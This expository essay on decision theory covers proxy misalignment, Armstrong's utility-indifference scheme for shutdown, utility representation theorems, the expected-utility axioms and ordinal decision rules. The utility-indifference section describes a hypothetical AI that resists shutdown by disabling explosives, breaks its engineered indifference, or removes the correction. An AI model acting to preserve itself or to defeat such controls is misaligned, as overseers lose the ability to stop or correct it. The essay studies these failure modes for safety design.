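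Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result of this kind. In their model, a state of the world is a list of numerical attributes. A human's utility depends on all of them, but a robot pursues a proxy, which is a utility function that depends on only some. Two states that differ only in the omitted attributes therefore tie for the robot. The model makes these assumptions:

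- The human's utility and the proxy are continuous, and each increases with every attribute it covers.
- Raising any attribute uses up more of a limited resource.
- Every attribute has a minimum.
- The robot can take any continuous path through the feasible states, as long as the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

If the state converges under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its highest value.

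Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total utility of about 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, maximizing it gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. This lowers total utility from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if the world started with 2 of each.

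Telling the robot to break ties in favor of beauty wouldn't help. Its highest reachable class contains only one state, the feasible state with the most happiness, so there is no tie to break. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stronger rule, which forbids the robot to change the omitted attributes at all. Starting from 3 of each, the robot could then raise happiness to about 3.58, for a total of 6.58, and every gain in the proxy would be a gain in true utility. But the robot would have to hold steady many attributes that nobody has listed for it. They also consider letting the human revise the proxy repeatedly as the world changes. Neth objects that the version guaranteed to reach the best state requires people to be able to measure every attribute, and they usually resort to a proxy because they can't.

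Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked through an example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy covered the first two, total utility rose, leveled off and then fell quickly. Utility eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

### How bad the result can get

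Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the robot eventually pushes the human's utility down to any level u or below, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for every u, the states that the resource limit allows and that have a utility of at least u form a compact set, ignoring the attributes' minimums. Compact here means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

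Neth points out that the theorem doesn't show that the minimums are low. His example satisfies the condition, but the world that started with 2 of each still improved, because beauty could not fall below 0. He also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, such as 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Maximizing happiness alone does the same kind of damage under this function as under x + y.

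The second objection is easy to answer, because the two functions put all states in the same order. Instead of requiring compactness for every number u, we can require it for the upper set of every state, again counting only the states that the resource limit allows. Both functions meet this condition, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof still works. It now shows that, for any given state, a low enough minimum guarantees that the robot's final state will rank no higher than that one.

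Neth prefers two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state has some omitted feature above its minimum. If it holds, maximizing the proxy can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The world that starts with 3 of each meets Actual Balance, because no feasible state without beauty has a total above 4.25, but the world that starts with 2 of each doesn't.

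Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so neither needs cardinal utilities. Both concern the long run and don't specify how soon the damage comes. Events outside the robot's control may also keep an omitted feature above its minimum.

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that should not count. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a high-reward goal through an instrumental state, which is valuable only because it leads to the goal. If the proxy gives the instrumental state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, an agent that maximizes average reward will stay in that state, because moving on to the goal would commit it to spending a very long time in another state afterward, which would lower its average.

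### Making an agent indifferent on purpose

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed using indifference as a safety measure. He imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against humanity. An AI that wants to survive has a reason to disable the explosives first. If it ranked the explosives going off and not going off equally, it would most likely leave them alone, because a plan that doesn't include disabling them is simpler and less likely to fail.

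He makes the AI indifferent to a chance event, such as the result of a quantum measurement, and connects the explosives to it. Consider all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the event. Let U₁ be the average utility, weighted by probability, of those in which the event happens, and U₀ the average of those in which it doesn't. Armstrong replaces the utility u of each world in which the event happens with

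v = u − U₁ + U₀

and leaves all other utilities unchanged. For example, suppose the AI expects a utility of 8 if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, two worlds are equally likely, with utilities 1 and 3, so their average is 2. The correction adds 6 to each, which makes them 7 and 9, with an average of 8. No single world has to tie with any other, because the AI is indifferent between two lotteries. Armstrong proves that, until the event, the AI's decisions don't depend on how likely the event is. The designers must be able to read and change the utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

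An ordering doesn't contain enough information to calculate the correction. The utilities 1, 3 and 8 put the three worlds in the same order as 1, 3 and 80, but the first set requires a correction of 6 and the second requires 78. If the correction were still 6 for the second set, the AI would compare an average of 8 with 80 and have a strong reason to prevent the explosion.

Small changes in payoffs also break the tie. Suppose something adds 0.01 to the utility of surviving, and nobody updates the correction. If the event has a probability of 0.9, preventing it is now worth 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the AI, so the AI will prevent it if it can do so by giving up less utility than that. The effort a plan takes can also break the tie in a way the designers don't want. If the easiest plan happens to involve cutting power to the building, and this disables the detonator, the AI will disable it even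 though it has no preference about the explosion.

Armstrong warned that the indifference might not last in an AI that rewrites itself. Another agent might threaten to blow up any AI with corrected utilities, which would give the AI a reason to remove the correction. The AI might also raise the value it places on defecting in worlds where the event never comes up, which the correction doesn't cover.

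Thornley cites two theorems according to which agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down if they meet some conditions that seem innocuous. One alternative to an exact tie is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can remain after a small improvement to either option.

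## When can an ordering be written as a utility function?

Armstrong's correction averages utilities, so it needs numbers, but an ordering contains only comparisons. The number of distinct ranks in the ordering and how they are packed together determine whether a utility function can represent it. Whether the sizes of the utilities mean anything depends on whether the agent also ranks lotteries.

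A relation can have a utility function only if it is complete and transitive, because "at least as large as" is complete and transitive on numbers. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) describes a casino owner whose preferences aren't complete. She prefers one game to another only if it is harder to win however many results the gambler may bet on. Suppose one game has three results with chances 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has chances 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The best bet on one result wins more often in the second game, but the best bet on two results wins more often in the first. She ranks neither game above the other and doesn't rank them equal, so no single function can represent her preferences.

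### Finite and countable orderings

With finitely many outcomes, every weak order has a utility function. Let u(X) be the number of outcomes that rank strictly below X. For A < B ~ C < D ~ E, nothing ranks below A, one outcome ranks below B and C, and three rank below D and E:

| Outcome | Outcomes strictly below it | u |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 |
| B, C | A | 1 |
| D, E | A, B, C | 3 |

To see that this always works, suppose X > Y. By transitivity, everything below Y is also below X. Y is below X but not below Y, so u(X) is larger than u(Y) by at least one. If X ~ Y, the same outcomes lie below both, so u(X) = u(Y). By completeness, any two outcomes are either ranked or tied, so these two cases cover every pair.

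Counting can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. If an agent ranks the fractions between 0 and 1 by size, every fraction above 0 has infinitely many others below it. We can use weights instead if the set of outcomes is countable, meaning that we can arrange its members in a list that eventually reaches each of them, as we can with the fractions. We give the first outcome on the list a weight of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, and define u(X) as the total weight of the outcomes below X. No total exceeds 1, and the earlier proof still works, because when X ranks above Y, Y's weight counts toward u(X) but not toward u(Y). If the list runs A, B, C, D, E, the utilities are 0 for A, ½ for B and C, and ⅞ for D and E.

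Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves a slightly stronger result, which requires only that the indifference classes be countable. A model can therefore have uncountably many outcomes and still have a utility function, provided that the agent is indifferent among enough of them. Fishburn's proof assigns numbers to the classes one at a time. A class that ranks above all the earlier ones gets a higher number, a class below them all gets a lower one, and a class between two of them gets a fraction between their numbers. Such a fraction always exists, because there is one between any two different numbers.

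### The general theorem

When there are uncountably many classes, a utility function exists exactly when the ordering has a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable set of outcomes such that, whenever X > Y, some outcome Z in the set satisfies X ≥ Z ≥ Y. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits the theorem to Garrett Birkhoff (1948) and Gérard Debreu (1954). According to Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, the modern proof relies on Georg Cantor's theorem about ordered sets.

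Fishburn regretted that the condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation, but the reference outcomes can be roughly pictured as marks on a ruler. The condition holds if countably many marks are enough to separate every pair of outcomes that the agent ranks differently. A mark may coincide with one of the two outcomes it separates. If it had to lie strictly between them, the whole numbers in their usual order would fail the condition, because no whole number lies between 1 and 2, even though each number can serve as its own utility.

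Given such a set, we can build the utility function with weights again. We list the reference outcomes and give the nth a weight of ½ⁿ. The score of X is the sum of the weights of the reference outcomes that rank at or below X, plus the sum of the weights of those strictly below X. Suppose X > Y, and let Z be a reference outcome with X ≥ Z ≥ Y. Every weight that counts toward Y's score also counts toward X's. If Z ranks strictly below X, the second sum includes Z's weight for X but not for Y. If Z ties with X, then Z ranks strictly above Y, so the first sum includes Z's weight for X but not for Y. X therefore scores higher than Y in both cases.

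In the other direction, suppose a utility function exists. For every pair of fractions, pick one outcome whose utility lies between them, if there is one. There are countably many pairs, so the chosen outcomes form a countable set. This set separates X from Y whenever a third outcome has a utility strictly between theirs. The only pairs left are jumps, where one class ranks directly above another with nothing in between. The utility intervals these jumps span do not overlap, and each contains a fraction, so there are countably many jumps. Adding one outcome from the upper side of each jump completes the set.

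An ordering with uncountably many jumps therefore has no utility function. Fishburn gives an example using the numbers from −1 to 1. The agent prefers numbers farther from 0 and, of two equally far away, prefers the positive one. Someone might likewise want to live as far as possible from a road and, at equal distances, prefer the east side. Each point on the east side ranks directly above its mirror image on the west side, so there is one jump for every distance.

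### The lexicographic plane

The standard counterexample is the lexicographic ordering of the plane, where each outcome is a pair of real numbers (x, y). The agent prefers a larger x and compares y values only when the x values are equal. The ordering is complete and transitive, and it has no ties.

Suppose it had a utility function u.

1. For every x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0). Choose a fraction r(x) strictly between these two utilities.
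2. If x′ > x, the agent prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), whatever the sizes of the second coordinates. Hence r(x′) > u(x′, 0) > u(x, 1) > r(x).
3. Different values of x therefore have different fractions. There are uncountably many values of x, so there would have to be uncountably many fractions. But the fractions are countable, so u cannot exist.

The proof uses only two values of y, so the counterexample still works when the second criterion can only be 1 or 2, as in the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) shows that it also works when the outcomes are bounded, using pairs of numbers between 0 and 1.

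Some lexicographic orderings can be written as utility functions. The chess player who puts the result first and style second has such an ordering. If style is a score from 0 to 1, we can give her 0 for a loss, 2 for a draw and 4 for a win, then add the style score. The best-looking draw gets 3, which is still below the ugliest win. This works because each value of the first criterion can have its own interval of the number line, and there is room for countably many separate intervals.

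The lexicographic ordering is not continuous. In a continuous ordering, if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers anything close enough to X to anything close enough to Y. The lexicographic agent prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0), but lowering the first coordinate of (1, 1) by any amount reverses the preference. Debreu proved that a continuous weak order on the plane always has a utility function. The number of points in the plane is not the obstacle, since Mandler constructs preferences that strictly rank every pair of points in the plane and still have a utility function.

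John Chipman showed in 1960 that an ordered list of utility functions can represent any weak order, with each function used only to break ties left by the earlier ones. For the plane, the list is x, then y. Mandler uses yes-or-no criteria in the same way and argues that the length of the list measures an ordering's simplicity better than the existence of a utility function does. With n indifference classes, the agent needs only log₂ n criteria, rounded up. In the running example, the two questions "Is it D or E?" and "Is it B or C?" are enough to rank all five outcomes.

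The counterexample can't arise in a finite model or in one that records every quantity to a fixed number of decimal places. But one commenter on *How Not to be Stupid* objected to treating real-valued utilities as a requirement of rationality, because some number systems, such as the surreal numbers, have total orders that don't fit into the real numbers.

### What relabeling leaves unchanged

Hicks and Allen argued that an ordering never determines a unique utility function. Replacing the utilities with other numbers preserves the ordering as long as equal utilities stay equal and larger ones stay larger. Any two functions that represent the same ordering are related in this way, because both give equal numbers to ties and a higher number to the preferred outcome. The utilities 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 for the three classes in the running example therefore contain the same information.

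A statement about utilities is a statement about the ordering only if it stays true or stays false under every such relabeling.

| Statement | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 100 | 1, 99, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is above B | True | True | True |
| B ties with C | True | True | True |
| Of A, B and C, the best are B and C | True | True | True |
| The step from A to B is larger than the step from B to D | False | False | True |
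| D has three times the utility of A | True | False | False |
| An even chance of A or D has a higher average utility than B | False | True | False |

The last row is the problem for an agent that doesn't fully control the result. With utilities 1, 2, 3, the gamble has the same average utility as B. With 1, 2, 100, its average is much higher than B's, and with 1, 99, 100, it is much lower. Multiplying these numbers by probabilities would give a definite answer, but that answer would depend on the arbitrary choice of labels.

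### What von Neumann and Morgenstern add

Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained meaningful gaps by asking the agent for more information. Their agent ranks lotteries as well as outcomes. If L and M are lotteries, then pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. The agent cares only about the final probability of each outcome, not about how many draws it takes to settle the matter. The theorem has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as for outcomes, now applied to lotteries. The other two are new:

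- **Independence:** for any lottery N and any probability p above 0, L ≥ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≥ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same thing into both sides never changes the preference.
- **Continuity:** if L > M > N, then some mixture of L and N with a small but positive chance of N is still better than M, and some mixture with a small but positive chance of L is still worse than M.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that L ≥ M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility as M. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so the functions that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form au + b, where a is positive and b is any constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way.

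We can find the utilities by calibration. We set A, the worst outcome, at 0 and D, one of the best, at 1. We then offer the agent a choice between B for sure and a lottery that gives D with probability p and A otherwise, and vary p until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.3, then u(B) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. C ties with B and E ties with D, so the utilities of A, B, C, D and E are 0, 0.3, 0.3, 1 and 1.

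We can use these numbers to compare other lotteries. Consider a lottery with a 25% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 25% chance of D. By independence, we may replace B with the lottery that ties with it. The total chance of D is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40, and otherwise the agent gets A. The agent prefers this to getting B for sure, which ties with only a 30% chance of D. The expected utility of the original lottery is also 0.40. With finitely many outcomes, the theorem's proof reduces every lottery in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

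The step from B to D is now 0.7, larger than the 0.3 step from A to B. On a scale from 20 to 70, B would be at 35 and the steps would be 35 and 15, still in the ratio 7 to 3. The ratio describes which risks the agent will accept. It doesn't show that the agent feels more than twice as strongly about getting D instead of B as about getting B instead of A, although an agent that did feel that way would need a good reason to accept risks that imply a different ratio.

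The calibration also determines the agent's choice in the earlier case, where neither lottery dominated. The steady plan has chances of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 for the three classes, from lowest to highest, and the risky plan has 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70. With B at 0.3, the steady plan has an expected utility of 0.45 and the risky plan 0.715, so the agent chooses the risky plan. With B at 0.9, the figures are 0.75 and 0.745, so it chooses the steady plan.

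If there are only two indifference classes, no calibration is necessary. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone deciding whether to give her sister penicillin. The sister will live with probability 0.9 with the penicillin and 0.3 without it. If life has utility 1 and death has utility 0, these probabilities are also the expected utilities of the two actions, and any other pair of numbers with life above death would favor the penicillin too. The essay also warns against confusing the utility of an outcome with the expected utility of an action. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck chose the action with the highest expected utility for her, but it doesn't follow that the outcome she valued was a feeling of her own.

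An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything or storing a utility function. The theorem guarantees only that some function exists for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value.

### Does steering require the axioms?

One argument derives the lottery axioms from the idea of a consistent direction of steering. An agent with such a direction must be able to rank outcomes, and the ranking can depend only on features of the world, not on who is steering. Two AI systems told to "make my owner rich" steer in different directions if they have different owners.

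The agent usually doesn't know which outcome an action will produce, so it must also rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Since the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, two actions that lead to the same lottery must tie. The argument depends on the agent being able to compare any two lotteries, an assumption many decision theorists dispute.

Independence then follows from considering events the agent can't influence. Suppose the friend driving to the airport has to choose between two roads, and there is a 3% chance that the airline has already canceled the flight. He prefers the north road if the flight is leaving and is indifferent if it isn't. The north road is better in one case and no worse in the other, so he should take it, and the exact chance of cancellation shouldn't matter.

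A different defense appeals to what happens to agents that violate the axioms. As Schwarz sets it out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility violates one of the axioms, and an agent that violates an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices sure to leave it worse off than it could have been. He asks whether such an argument can support expected utility as a general decision rule.

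### Rejecting independence

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In the usual version, A is nothing, B is a million dollars and D is five million. The agent draws one of a hundred tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | B | B | B |
| First choice, risky | A | D | B |
| Second choice, safe | B | B | A |
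| Second choice, risky | A | D | A |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 give the same prize whichever option the agent takes, and each option's prizes on tickets 1–11 are the same in both choices. Independence therefore requires the agent to choose safe both times or risky both times, unless it is indifferent. If A has utility 0 and D has utility 1, expected utility favors the safe option in both choices when B's utility is above 10/11 and the risky option in both when it is below.

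People who reject independence reply that the tickets shouldn't be judged one at a time. The safe option in the first choice guarantees a million dollars, and a guarantee is a property of the whole lottery. *Risk-weighted* theories take such properties into account. For example, an agent might go up the utility scale one class at a time and multiply each increase in utility by the square of the probability of getting at least that far, where expected utility would use the probability itself. With B at 0.5, the first choice gives 0.5 for safe and about 0.495 for risky, and the second gives about 0.006 for safe and 0.01 for risky. An agent following this rule therefore makes the common choices, safe in the first case and risky in the second. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports expected utility on the grounds that a good decision rule weighs every outcome in proportion to its probability,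 but risk-weighted theorists reject that premise.

Such an agent would also mislead an observer who calibrated it in the usual way. The agent would be indifferent between B and a 71% chance of D, since 0.71² is about 0.5, and the observer would record B's utility as 0.71.

The argument from sure loss applies to this agent. Suppose it holds the risky option in the first choice. It prefers the safe one, so it pays a small fee to switch. If it then learns that its ticket is among the first eleven, it faces a choice between B for sure and a 10/11 chance of D. It values the chance of D at about 0.83 and B at 0.5, so it pays another fee to switch back. Whatever its ticket, it ends up with what it would have had without switching, minus one or two fees.

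An agent that looks ahead can avoid this by refusing to pay the first fee, because it foresees that it would switch back. But unless it can commit in advance to not switching back, it must keep the risky option even though it prefers the safe one. The argument therefore shows only that an agent that violates independence needs foresight, and sometimes the ability to commit in advance, to avoid losing money.

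Defenders of independence can also redescribe the outcomes. Suppose a parent has one old car and two children, doesn't mind which child gets it, and strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing. Independence rules this out if there are only two outcomes, because a mixture of two tied outcomes must tie with both. But the parent may care how the decision is made, in which case "the younger child got the car in a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the younger child got the car because I chose her". The parent would probably object to letting a moody neighbor decide, even if each child's chance were still one half, which suggests that the parent cares about fairness rather than the probabilities.

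Redescribing the outcomes can also make the Allais choices fit expected utility, if "nothing, after turning down a sure million" counts as worse than plain "nothing". As with the Tuesday and Wednesday dinners, though, the new description needs independent support. The parent's case has that support, because there is other evidence that people care about fair procedures. In the Allais case, the support depends on whether the person would regret turning down the million, and someone who expects no regret may still make the same two choices.

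### Rejecting continuity

Suppose an agent regards A as so terrible that it won't accept any chance of A, however small, to get D instead of B. Consider a lottery that gives D with probability p and A otherwise. The agent prefers B to the lottery at every p below 1, and prefers the lottery at p = 1, where it is certain to get D. This violates continuity. Because no value of p makes the agent indifferent, calibration can't assign B a number.

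The agent ranks lotteries over A, B and D lexicographically, like the points of the plane in the earlier example. It first compares the chances of A, preferring the smaller, and compares the chances of D only if those are equal. The chance of A can take uncountably many values, so by the earlier proof no utility function of any kind represents this ranking, although one does represent the ranking of the three outcomes by themselves.

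Such preferences may be less reasonable than they sound. Most people seem to satisfy continuity in everyday matters. People who would never knowingly trade a life for ten dollars will drive an extra mile to save ten dollars, even though this slightly raises their risk of a fatal crash.

The argument from steering doesn't depend on the axiom. The argument's defenders can concede that an agent with absolute priorities still has a consistent direction. With finitely many outcomes, an agent that satisfies the other three axioms and isn't indifferent between all lotteries still has a utility function for its most important concern. It never chooses a lottery when another available one has a higher expected value of that function, and its lesser concerns matter only in exact ties. For the agent that dreads A, the function is 0 for A and 1 for B and D. Exact ties are rare, since almost any action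 changes the chance of A a little. Even when the agent's estimates are equal, it would usually do better to refine them than to turn to its lesser concerns.

Commenters on *How Not to be Stupid* disagreed about whether this makes absolute priorities pointless. One argued that outside toy examples, only the highest priority level would ever affect a decision, so real-valued utilities lose nothing. Another replied that people who would let any number of others get a speck of dust in the eye to spare one person from torture don't spend their lives reducing the risk of torture, and don't ignore minor inconveniences either. That is true, but it counts against the claim that these people's priorities are absolute, because someone who accepts a tiny added risk of catastrophe for a small convenience is willing to trade one for the other at some rate.

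Continuity is more disputed when a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes. If the axiom covers all such lotteries, the utility function must be bounded. Some ethical theories require an agent to value each additional life saved equally, no matter how many have already been saved, and a bounded utility function rules this out.

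## What does an ordering leave undecided when results are uncertain?

An observer who has calibrated an agent's utilities can predict its choice between any two lotteries. If she knows only the ordering, she can predict only some of these choices. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post about ways to measure steering, Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of optimization, gave an example of a choice she can't predict.

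His ordering has no ties: A < B < C < D < E. The agent is at C and can take one of two actions. The cautious action leads to B with probability 0.3 and to D with probability 0.7. The bold action leads to A with probability 0.4 and to E with probability 0.6. Which has the higher expected utility depends on the numbers we assign to the outcomes:

| Utilities of A, B, C, D, E | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
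| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

All three sets of utilities fit the ordering. Altair concluded that the agent needs some numerical measure of how much better E is than D, and of the other gaps. The cautious action is better exactly when

0.4 × (u(B) − u(A)) + 0.1 × (u(D) − u(B)) > 0.6 × (u(E) − u(D)).

The utility of C doesn't matter here, because neither action leads to C. It would matter if the agent could also stay at C. With utilities 0, 2, 3.9, 4 and 5, staying would be worth 3.9, more than either action is worth.

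### When ranks are enough

Some choices between lotteries don't depend on the sizes of the utility gaps between classes. Suppose an ordering has finitely many indifference classes, ranked from 1 (the worst) to n (the best), and let L and M be two lotteries over them. Every utility function that fits the ordering gives L a higher expected utility than M if and only if L stochastically dominates M. This means that L gives at least as high a chance as M of finishing at each rank or above, and a higher chance for at least one rank.

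To prove this, let uₖ be the utility of rank k, and let Lₖ and Mₖ be the chances that each lottery finishes at rank k or above. Under L, the agent always gets at least u₁. It gains the step from rank 1 to rank 2 with probability L₂, the step from rank 2 to rank 3 with probability L₃, and so on. The same holds for M, so the difference between their expected utilities is

(u₂ − u₁)(L₂ − M₂) + (u₃ − u₂)(L₃ − M₃) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)(Lₙ − Mₙ).

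1. Suppose L dominates M. Every step in utility is positive, no difference in chances is negative, and at least one is positive. The sum is therefore positive, whatever the sizes of the steps.
2. Suppose L doesn't dominate M. If the chances are the same at every rank, the two lotteries tie under every utility function. Otherwise Lₖ is smaller than Mₖ for some k. Make the step up to rank k equal to 1, and make all the other steps so small that together they come to less than Mₖ − Lₖ. The sum is then negative, so this utility function favors M.

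If the chances differ and neither lottery dominates, some utility functions favor L, some favor M, and some make them tie. In Altair's example, neither action dominates. The cautious action gives a better chance of reaching B or above (1 against 0.6) and D or above (0.7 against 0.6), but the bold action gives a better chance of reaching E.

When results are uncertain, an observer can't always tell from the ordering alone which of two agents steers better. Suppose there are four ranks, and one agent reaches the best half the time and the third-best otherwise, while a second agent reaches the second-best 99% of the time and the worst otherwise. The first agent is more likely to finish in the top rank (0.5 against 0) and to avoid the bottom (1 against 0.99), but the second is more likely to finish in the top two (0.99 against 0.5). With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, the first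 agent has slightly higher expected utility, 2.00 against 1.98. Raising the utility of the second-best outcome from 2 to 2.9 puts the second agent well ahead, by about 2.87 to 2.00, without changing the ordering.

Dominance settles choices less often when there are more ranks. If we pick two lotteries over n ranks at random, with all lotteries equally likely, one dominates the other with probability 2/n. That is 100% with two ranks, 40% with five and 2% with a hundred. An agent with many ties has fewer ranks, so its ordering tends to settle more of its choices. Real options aren't random, though. A driver who leaves for the airport half an hour earlier may improve his chances at every rank, if he doesn't mind the wait.

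The theorem also holds for the risk-weighted agent that multiplies each step by the square of the probability of getting that far, because squaring two probabilities doesn't change which is larger. But this agent breaks the tie in the last row of the table, valuing the cautious action at 1.98 and the bold one at 1.44. So when neither lottery dominates, the observer needs to know both the agent's utilities and how it treats risk.

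### Where to aim a dart

In darts, the highest-scoring spot isn't always the best place to aim. The board has 20 numbered sectors, and a narrow ring that crosses them triples their value. Treble 20 gives the highest score, 60, but the sectors on either side of 20 are worth only 5 and 1. Treble 19 is worth 57, and the sectors next to 19 are worth 3 and 7. Each point the thrower could aim at gives her a different lottery over the scores.

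Suppose a moderate player hits the treble she aims at with probability 0.1, the rest of that sector with probability 0.4, and each neighboring sector with probability 0.25, always outside the double and treble rings. A better player's chances are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average scores are:

| Aim | Moderate player | Better player |
|---|---|---|
| Treble 20 | 15.5 | 28.6 |
| Treble 19 | 15.8 | 27.6 |

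Both players rank the scores the same way, but they should aim at different places. The sizes of the scores matter too. If treble 20 were worth 70, the ranking wouldn't change, but the moderate player would average 16.5 by aiming at it and should switch.

More careful calculations also show that the best aim depends on accuracy. According to *Darts Analysis* (2025), Tibshirani, Price and Taylor found in 2011 that players with some control should aim for treble 20 or treble 19, and players with low accuracy for the bullseye. *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)* (2024) allows the horizontal and vertical spread of the throws to differ. As the spread grows, the best point to aim at jumps from one part of the board to another. Aiming there scores up to 7.5 more points a turn than always aiming at treble 20, though the advantage becomes negligible for less accurate players.

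*Where to stand when playing darts?* (2020) assumes that the dart is equally likely to land anywhere in a disc around the point of aim. A disc with a radius of less than about 4 mm fits inside treble 20, so every dart scores 60. At a radius of 33.6 mm, the average score starts to rise as the disc grows, so a slightly less accurate player can do better on average. A more accurate player's lottery over scores therefore doesn't always dominate a less accurate player's.

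The problem disappears when there are only two ranks, as in the penicillin decision. A player who will win if her last dart hits a particular double, and lose otherwise, should aim wherever her chance of hitting that double is highest.

### Rules that use only ranks

The dominance theorem is about utilities, but an agent could use a rule that doesn't involve them. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied two such rules, one that maximizes a quantile of the result and one that maximizes the chance of passing a fixed threshold. The 0.3 quantile of a lottery is the lowest rank for which the chance of finishing at that rank or below is at least 0.3. The median is the 0.5 quantile. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derived the quantile rule from axioms and treated judging actions by their worst or best case as its two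 extremes.

A further rule compares two lotteries by imagining an independent draw from each and asking which is more likely to give the better result. The rules disagree about Altair's example:

| Rule | Cautious | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | B | A | Cautious |
| Median | D | E | Bold |
| Best case | D | E | Bold |
| Chance of C or above | 0.7 | 0.6 | Cautious |
| Chance of E | 0 | 0.6 | Bold |
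| More likely to do better | 0.4 | 0.6 | Bold |

The cautious action does better at quantiles up to 0.4, and the bold action does better at higher ones. The agent doesn't have to choose utilities, but it does have to choose a quantile or a threshold, which the ordering doesn't supply either.

Each rule also ignores how likely the results are. The worst-case rule ranks B for sure above a lottery that gives A one time in a million and E otherwise. It will also rank most actions equally, since almost every real action has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. An agent following the best-case rule will accept almost any risk for a tiny chance of E.

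The median rule ranks a 51% chance of E and a 49% chance of A as equal to E for sure. *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988) notes that both of Manski's rules satisfy weak stochastic dominance, so they never rank a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it. They can still rank the two as equal, as the median rule does here.

The median rule also violates independence. An agent that follows it prefers the bold action to the safe option, which guarantees D, because the medians are E and D. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the result will be A whatever the agent does. The bold action then leads to E only 36% of the time, so its median falls to A. The safe option leads to D 60% of the time, so its median is still D. The agent now prefers the safe option because of an event it can't influence.

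A fixed threshold avoids this problem, because maximizing the chance of passing it is the same as maximizing expected utility when every outcome that passes has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. In effect, the agent replaces its ordering with one that has only two indifference classes. If the threshold is C, the agent won't take an improvement from D to E even when it has no downside.

Ignoring the extremes can also be an advantage. Rostek suggests that quantile rules are useful for designing economic policy and for categorical results, which can be ranked but have no natural numerical values. The median stays the same if someone revises their estimate of how bad the worst result would be, as long as its rank doesn't change. Health economists, by contrast, usually measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, a cardinal scale. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation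 of Social Welfare?* (2025) considers judging policies by a quantile of people's welfare instead of the mean. It notes that health economists don't seem to have estimated such quantiles from people's stated choices.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Choosing whichever lottery is more likely to do better can produce cycles, although this rule always favors a lottery that dominates. Suppose we write the outcomes of Altair's example on three ten-sided dice. The first has C on every face, the second has A on four faces and D on six, and the third has B on six faces and E on four.

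| Comparison | Chance that the first-named die does better |
|---|---|
| Second against first | 0.60 |
| Third against second | 0.64 |
| First against third | 0.60 |

The third die beats the second when it shows E, which has probability 0.4, or when it shows B and the second shows A, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Such dice are called non-transitive. An agent that follows the rule prefers the second die to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. If it holds the first die, it will pay a small fee to swap it for the second, another to swap the second for the third, and another to get the first die back. These preferences aren't transitive, so no utility function can represent them.

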